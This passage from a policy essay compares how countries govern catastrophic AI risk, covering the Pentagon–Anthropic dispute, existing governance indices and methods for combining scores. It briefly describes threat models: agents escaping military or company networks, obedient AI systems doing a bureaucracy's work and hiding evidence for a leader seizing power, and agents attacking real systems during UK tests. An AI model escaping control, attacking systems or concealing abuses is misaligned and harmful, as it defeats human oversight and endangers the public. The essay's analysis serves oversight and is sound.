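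There are decent reasons for such exemptions. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and a public report on a military system could reveal the system's weaknesses to an enemy. The EU's rules still cover systems that also have civilian uses, so the gap is narrower than it first appears.

Military AI should be inspected even when it is secret. An agent that escapes from a military network is at least as dangerous as one that escapes from a company, and armed forces are an obvious place for someone to use AI to seize power. A state could apply the same safety tests to its own systems as to companies' systems, using inspectors with security clearances who report to a court or a legislative committee.

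### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the end of the week to allow his department unrestricted use of its models, according to Brookings' *Does the Anthropic-Pentagon feud mean the end of responsible AI?* Anthropic refused because it was concerned about mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. On 27 February, Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries, as Axios' *AI+ Government* notes.

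In *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Duffy argues that the declaration was so broad that it can only have been an attempt to destroy Anthropic. OpenAI soon announced an agreement with the Pentagon and said it had secured all the safety terms Anthropic wanted, plus others. If that is accurate, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI after blacklisting Anthropic for insisting on them.

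Courts have reached different conclusions about the Pentagon's two supply chain risk designations of Anthropic, which rest on different legal rules. In August a federal judge in California found that one was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to refuse national security tasks that the Pentagon believed its contract allowed (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work.

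The Pentagon has a point that elected leaders should decide how the military uses AI. They answer to the public for the use of force, and an army cannot rely on a tool that its maker might disable during a war. But the department could have dealt with that problem by buying from another company. When it instead called Anthropic a security risk, it gave every developer reason to fear that keeping a safety limit could lose them much more than one contract.

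The case also shows that the indicators of will have to include the purpose for which a government uses its powers. An observer who counted only the use of strong powers against a powerful firm would score the case in favour of safety, even though the government was trying to remove a developer's limits.

### Could strong control help someone seize power?

Today, a president who wants to break the law needs help from many soldiers and civil servants. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues that they are an important check on the executive, because they have their own values, a duty to uphold the constitution and a fear of prosecution. AI systems built to obey would have none of these. One system might eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy and hide the evidence, so a leader would need far fewer willing people.

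Safety measures can add to this danger by restricting who may use the strongest models. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that control over AI becomes more concentrated as access narrows. Under the June executive order, the government and the developer jointly choose the "trusted partners" that get a model early. A government could use that choice to reward its friends.

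But a weak state is not safe either. The leading developers already hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and their executives could misuse them too. If the government cannot inspect or stop these companies, that power will stay concentrated in them.

Some powers are also more useful than others to someone planning to seize control. Demanding exclusive access to a model, or making a company remove its safeguards for government use, gives an official capabilities that ordering the model's withdrawal does not. Powers to stop a model are therefore easier to justify, although officials could still abuse them by shutting down only their opponents' models.

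### What the checks cost in speed

| Check | Abuse it could prevent | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Court review | Orders with no legal basis or an improper motive | Weeks or months if it comes first; little if the order takes effect at once |
| Published standards | Harsher treatment of one company for the same test result | Months to write, then almost none |
| Legislative oversight | Secret or unlimited use of AI by the executive | Possibly years if each use needs a vote; little if a committee reviews it afterwards |
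| Independent regulator | Orders that punish critics or protect friends | Little, once it has staff |

Published standards seem to offer the best trade-off between benefit and delay. They would have made it easier to see whether officials had a good reason to treat Mythos and GPT-5.5 differently, and they can also speed up decisions. Standards go out of date, though, so someone has to revise them. An independent regulator also adds little delay to decisions, but it can be slow to set up, and a government that controls its budget can still weaken it.

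Courts are slower and cannot supply missing rules. Anthropic won a preliminary injunction in California four weeks after the Pentagon's declaration, and the full ruling took about six months. According to the Cato Institute, the California judge, Rita Lin, said disputes over surveillance and autonomous weapons were not for her court to resolve in that case. The institute argues that Congress should resolve them.

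LawAI proposes a much stronger role for Congress. Legislators would list sensitive government activities, such as criminal investigations, prosecutions and domestic military deployments, and ban most AI from them by default. For the government to use a system in one of these activities, the president would have to submit its technical details, safeguards and test results, and Congress would have to pass a law approving it. Narrow AI systems would be exempt, as would development and testing. A new office of technical experts would advise both parties.

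LawAI concedes that a gridlocked Congress could severely impair the government's ability to function. This is a serious concern because gridlock could delay a useful system for years.

But delaying some decisions does more harm than delaying others. An emergency order to stop escaped agents should take effect before anyone reviews it. If officials want AI to choose whom to prosecute, a six-month delay may reduce efficiency but will rarely make a catastrophe more likely, so they can get approval first. War is the hardest case, because an army whose enemy has automated its forces cannot wait for a vote. A legislature could approve military systems in peacetime and decide then which changes commanders may make without asking again.

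## How should the criteria be combined into a judgement of one country?

A country can have strict rules and capable testers but a regulator with hardly any staff. Several research groups turn mixed records like this into a single score or a set of grades. The results are easy to quote, but most cover AI policy in general, so a high score may have little to do with catastrophic risk.

### What the existing indices measure

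*AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) scored 40 countries on measures ranging from patents to legislation. Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, also leads the team behind the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025) and co-leads the programme that produced the November 2026 World Internet Conference report. Agreement among these three publications is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent teams.

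Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai wrote another index, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Global AI Governance Index (2026)*. Prabhakar and colleagues, from American and Indian universities, designed a framework for scoring policy texts. So far they have illustrated only one criterion, legal force. The EU and South Korea would get 5 out of 5 on it for their AI laws, and Singapore would get 2 for its voluntary guidance.

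| Index | Coverage | Parts closest to catastrophic risk | Share of the total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Internet Conference | 24 countries, 22 indicators | Safety research, adversarial testing, deployment control, independent verification, cross-border warnings | No total; 5 of the 22 indicators |
| Prabhakar and colleagues | 25 criteria, no full country scores yet | The category on AI risk and safety | 20% |
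| Zeng and colleagues | 40 countries, 43 indicators | Legislation, including data protection | About 3.6% |
| *Global Index for AI Safety* | 40 countries, six pillars | Planning for existential risks, and parts of other pillars | One pillar of the six |
| Center for Global AI Innovative Governance | 40 economies, 37 indicators | Parts of the "responsibility" dimension | Less than 25% |

The AGILE Index has four equally weighted pillars, and one of them is the country's level of AI development, so a quarter of the score rewards research, infrastructure and industry. Legislation is one of seven dimensions in another pillar and counts for about 3.6% of the total, while the public's understanding of AI counts for 5%. In Prabhakar's framework, red teaming and auditing together count for 4%, the same as economic growth. These weights are a poor guide to catastrophic risk, though they may suit a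 government that wants a broad review of its AI policy.

Some indicators give countries credit for practices that can increase catastrophic risk. The AGILE Index counts influential open models and datasets in a country's favour, and the Fudan index counts the supply of open-weight models, both as ways of sharing AI's benefits. But the safeguards in the biorisk forecast included keeping the weights of frontier models closed.

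The *Global Index for AI Safety* is closer to the subject, but its totals can still mislead. It found that none of the 40 governments had a strategy for existential risks, yet it gave the United States 76 out of 100. Belgium scored 17.1 and Russia 27.4, even though Belgium is subject to the EU AI Act. The Act's duties for frontier developers had not taken effect when the index came out in February 2025. The index also gives credit for national safety institutes, research papers and signatures on international statements, and Belgium had few of these.

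The World Internet Conference report is the most useful of the five for judging catastrophic risk, partly because it publishes no totals or rankings. It grades each country from D to S on each indicator and treats the top two grades, A and S, as "relatively stable arrangements". Five of the 24 countries received an A or S for deployment control, and six did for incident reporting. The report lists incident reporting under misuse, not among its five indicators for catastrophic risk. Adding the misuse indicators brings the number of relevant indicators to seven of 22.

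To get an A or S for deployment control in the report, a country must have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI product since January 2024, so an unused law is not enough. But decisions by data-protection, consumer and competition authorities also count, so a privacy regulator that blocked a chatbot over its handling of personal data would apparently qualify. Someone assessing catastrophic risk would have to check which hazard each case concerned.

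### Did preparedness scores predict deaths from COVID-19?

The Global Health Security Index is a rare preparedness ranking that can be compared with what happened next. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published it with the Economist Intelligence Unit in October 2019, just before the pandemic. It scored 195 countries on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100, the United Kingdom second with 77.9, and New Zealand 35th with 54.

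By the end of 2021, the United States had reported more than 800,000 deaths from COVID-19, or roughly 250 per 100,000 people. New Zealand had reported about 50, or one per 100,000.

Two countries are weak evidence, but *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) also found that the scores were a poor guide across 177 countries and territories. Up to September 2021, preparedness indices had no meaningful association with either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Infection rates were lower where people trusted their government and each other more, and where there was less corruption.

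Ledesma and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality standardised for under-reporting and age structure* (2023). Using estimates of excess deaths (deaths above the number expected without the pandemic) and adjusting for age and income, they found that countries with higher scores had lower mortality. But the result did not hold when they used excess-death estimates from the World Health Organization or The Economist, which rely more heavily on reported COVID-19 deaths. Several of them had also worked on the index.

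Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers count deaths. Suppose two countries each lose 1,000 people per million, but one has good laboratories and records 900 of those deaths, while the other records 300. The better-prepared country then appears to have three times the death rate. Rich countries also tend to have high preparedness scores and older populations, which were much more likely to die if infected. Studies that ignore these differences make preparedness look less effective than it was.

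Another explanation is that a capacity score does not measure whether a government will use its capacity or whether the public will cooperate. The United States received the lowest possible score for public confidence in government in the 2019 index, but it still ranked first because this was one item among many and it scored well on others.

The studies do not show that preparation is useless. American laboratories and money helped produce vaccines quickly, which saved lives in other countries too, and a comparison of national death rates does not count those lives as a benefit of American preparation. But the evidence that the index predicts outcomes is weak, and nobody should have relied on it to forecast how one country would do.

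AI indices deserve at least as much caution. Researchers could test the health index against millions of deaths and still disagree about it, and there have been no AI catastrophes against which to test AI indices. National outcomes would also be the wrong measure, because a model trained in one country can enable an attack in another.

### Three ways to combine the scores

Two invented states show how much it matters how the criteria are combined. An observer has scored each state from 0 to 1 on six features and will judge political will separately, based on the government's earlier decisions.

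| Feature | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Disclosure | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Testing | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Security | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Enforcement | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Halting power | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| **Average** | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| **Geometric mean** | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| **Lowest score** | 0.1 | 0.6 |

State A has detailed laws and good tests, but its regulator is weak and nobody can stop a dangerous model. State B is mediocre on every criterion. Averaging the criteria puts State A slightly ahead because its excellent laws offset its inability to stop a dangerous model.

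The geometric mean is the sixth root of the product of the six scores. State A's scores multiply to about 0.0104, which gives a geometric mean of 0.47. A low score lowers the result much more than it would in an ordinary average, so State B scores higher. State B's lead is even larger if the observer uses only the lowest score.

State B would probably cope better with a dangerous model. State A's testers would be more likely to find the danger, but its officials could do little about it.

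The geometric mean is too sensitive to small differences between low scores. If another observer gave State A 0.01 for halting power instead of 0.1, its geometric mean would fall from 0.47 to 0.32, while its average would barely change. No one can judge halting power precisely enough to tell 0.1 from 0.01. Judging a country by its lowest score has a different weakness, because State A could then perfect its laboratory security without improving its result.

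All three methods also treat the scores as measured quantities, although the scores only rank countries. An observer who gives one country 0.8 for testing and another 0.4 has judged the first country's tests to be better, but has not shown that they are twice as good. Prabhakar and colleagues make the same point about their 1-to-5 scale, where the gap between 1 and 2 need not equal the gap between 4 and 5.

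### When can one feature make up for another?

An average is reasonable when a country can do the same job in several ways. Government scientists and independent private auditors can both test a model, so a country with excellent auditors needs fewer scientists of its own. Screening DNA orders can partly make up for weak safeguards on models, though only against biological attacks.

In other cases, one feature depends on another. A fine won't deter anyone if the regulator can't discover the breach, and a model's safeguards are of little use once someone has stolen the weights. Adding the scores is misleading in these cases, as the earlier calculation of the chances of stopping a dangerous model showed. A geometric mean or the lowest score is more suitable.

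To tell the two cases apart, an observer can imagine that one feature is missing and ask how much the others could still achieve. The features are substitutes if the others could still provide most of the reduction in risk, but the country needs them all if the others would lose most of their value.

This suggests taking the best score within each group of substitutes, then the lowest score across the groups. Officials can learn of a danger through disclosure or testing, so State A gets 0.9 for finding out. They can respond through enforcement or halting power, so it gets 0.2 for responding. Its rules score 0.9 and its security 0.8, so its overall score is the lowest of the four, 0.2. State B gets 0.6, so the two states rank in the same order as with the geometric mean, but this method also shows that State A's main problem is its government's inability to respond.

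The grouping is open to dispute. A developer can't disclose a capability it hasn't discovered, so disclosure can only partly replace testing. Enforcement and halting power are also imperfect substitutes, since a fine imposed two years later does not stop a model that is already attacking other computers. An observer who thinks a country needs both enforcement and halting power would give State A 0.1 for responding.

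The right grouping also depends on the hazard, as the example of DNA screening shows. If no court can review how the government uses its halting power, a higher score for that criterion might even mean a greater risk of a seizure of power. Separate judgements about misuse, loss of control and the seizure of power are therefore better than one combined number.

### A procedure for a fair comparison

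An observer who wants to compare countries fairly could proceed as follows:

1. Fix a date and list the laws and official decisions that count, including those of any state or province that hosts developers.
2. Choose the features, the weights and the method of combination before scoring any country.
3. Give each feature one score for what the texts provide and another for what officials and developers have done.
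4. Mark a feature as unknown if the evidence cannot settle it.
5. Have at least two people score each country separately, and publish how far they disagreed before they discussed it.
6. State how much frontier development the country hosts.
7. Repeat the calculation with other reasonable weights, and report whether the order changes.

The date of the evidence matters because a single decision can change a ranking. According to Zeng and colleagues, China overtook the United States at the top of the AGILE Index mainly because President Trump repealed Executive Order 14110. The World Internet Conference report came out in November 2026, but its evidence stops on 31 August, so it leaves out the White House Accord and the EU's October questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

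The judgement also depends on which levels of government are counted. The AGILE Index counts only national legislation, and Prabhakar's framework excludes state laws unless the user chooses to include them. Under those rules, the United States gets no credit for the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, although California's already applies to several of the most important developers.

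A state can do well on the text of its laws and badly in practice, or the reverse. The EU has a clear legal power to seek a model's withdrawal but has not used it, while the United States got two models taken offline without a clear statute. A combined score would make them look alike, although the EU needs to show that it will act and the United States needs a better law.

A country's texts can make its AI governance look better than it is, as Schwab and colleagues' findings show. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions they studied had at least one provision in each of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only five had more than one in every area, and only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI had the power to act on what they found.

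Company conduct provides some evidence of how governance works in practice, but it has to be interpreted carefully. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes the EU as a leader in safety regulation and notes that the top European company, Mistral, scored last on safety. This suggests that good law has not made Mistral careful. But Schwab and colleagues place Mistral's models below the frontier, so its score is weak evidence of whether the AI Act has changed what the leading American developers do.

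**Unknown features** can change the result more than the choice of weights does. Suppose State A's halting power depends on a secret emergency plan, so the observer cannot score it. Prabhakar and colleagues would leave out the item and average the other five, raising State A's score from 0.62 to 0.72. The AGILE Index fills many gaps from a country's related scores, which would also give 0.72. State A would therefore score higher under both methods by hiding its weakest feature. The World Internet Conference report records "No" when its researchers find no evidence, and treating that as zero would give 0.60.

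Showing the whole range is more honest. If the unknown score could be anything from 0 to 1, State A's average lies between 0.60 and 0.77. Prabhakar and colleagues require evaluators to report how much of the framework they could score, which would at least warn readers about the gap. They also distinguish a search that shows a provision is absent from one that fails, for instance because nobody could obtain the document or a reliable translation.

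**Frontier development** is very unevenly distributed. According to *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*, Data Party THU's summary of figures from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the United States produced 50 landmark models in 2025, China 31, South Korea five, and Canada, France and the United Kingdom one each. The same improvement in governance would affect 50 times as many of these models in the United States as in the United Kingdom.

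An observer should use these shares to judge how much a country's weaknesses matter to the world, and should not multiply its score by them. Otherwise a badly governed state that scores 0.3 and has half of the world's models would get 0.3 × 50 = 15 points, and a well-governed one that scores 0.9 and has 1% would get 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. It makes more sense to multiply the share by the gap between the country's score and 1. That gives 0.7 × 50 = 35 for the large state and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for the small one, and shows where reform would help most.

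Counts of models are only a rough measure of this share. Many landmark models are not at the frontier, and published counts miss the powerful models that developers keep to themselves. A count of one British model also seems low for the country where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, so the figures probably depend on how researchers assign a multinational company's work. The counts also leave out states whose power over developers comes from hosting large computing facilities.

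If the observer uses an average, the weights decide whether State A or State B ranks higher. State A averages 0.85 on its four strong features and 0.15 on enforcement and halting power. If those two weak features have a combined weight of *w*, State A's score is 0.85 − 0.7*w*. With equal weights, *w* is about 33% and State A leads, but it falls behind State B once *w* exceeds about 36%. Nobody can confidently defend 33% over 37%, so a fair report would say that the average cannot show which state ranks higher.

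### What secrecy does to a score

Secrecy can make a state's AI governance look worse than it is. The UK publishes some of what its AI Security Institute finds, while the NSA classifies its cyber tests and CAISI stopped publishing results in June. An index based on public evidence could therefore give the United States too little credit for testing. Chinese regulators could also lose credit, because they have given companies much of their guidance in private meetings.

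Secrecy can also make a state look better. The *Global Index for AI Safety* gives a country a lower score if the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor records more AI safety incidents there. A government that hides incidents, or prevents the press from reporting them, will tend to do well on this measure. Britain could lose points because its institute disclosed that agents had attacked real systems during tests, although the disclosure is a sign of good governance. Incident counts should therefore be left out of the score unless the observer also knows how hard each country looks for incidents and how freely people can report them.

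How much credit to give a secret measure depends on how it is supposed to work. A penalty or a power to halt work deters developers only if they know about it, so developers should be able to confirm that it exists. A journalist who finds that no developer has heard of a supposed power has good reason to give it a low score. Tests can work in secret, because officials can give the developer the results privately.

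A government can also provide evidence without revealing how its tests work by publishing short records of them or by letting a legislative committee with security clearance read the full results. If it does neither, the score for practice should stay unknown, and the range of possible totals should stay wide.
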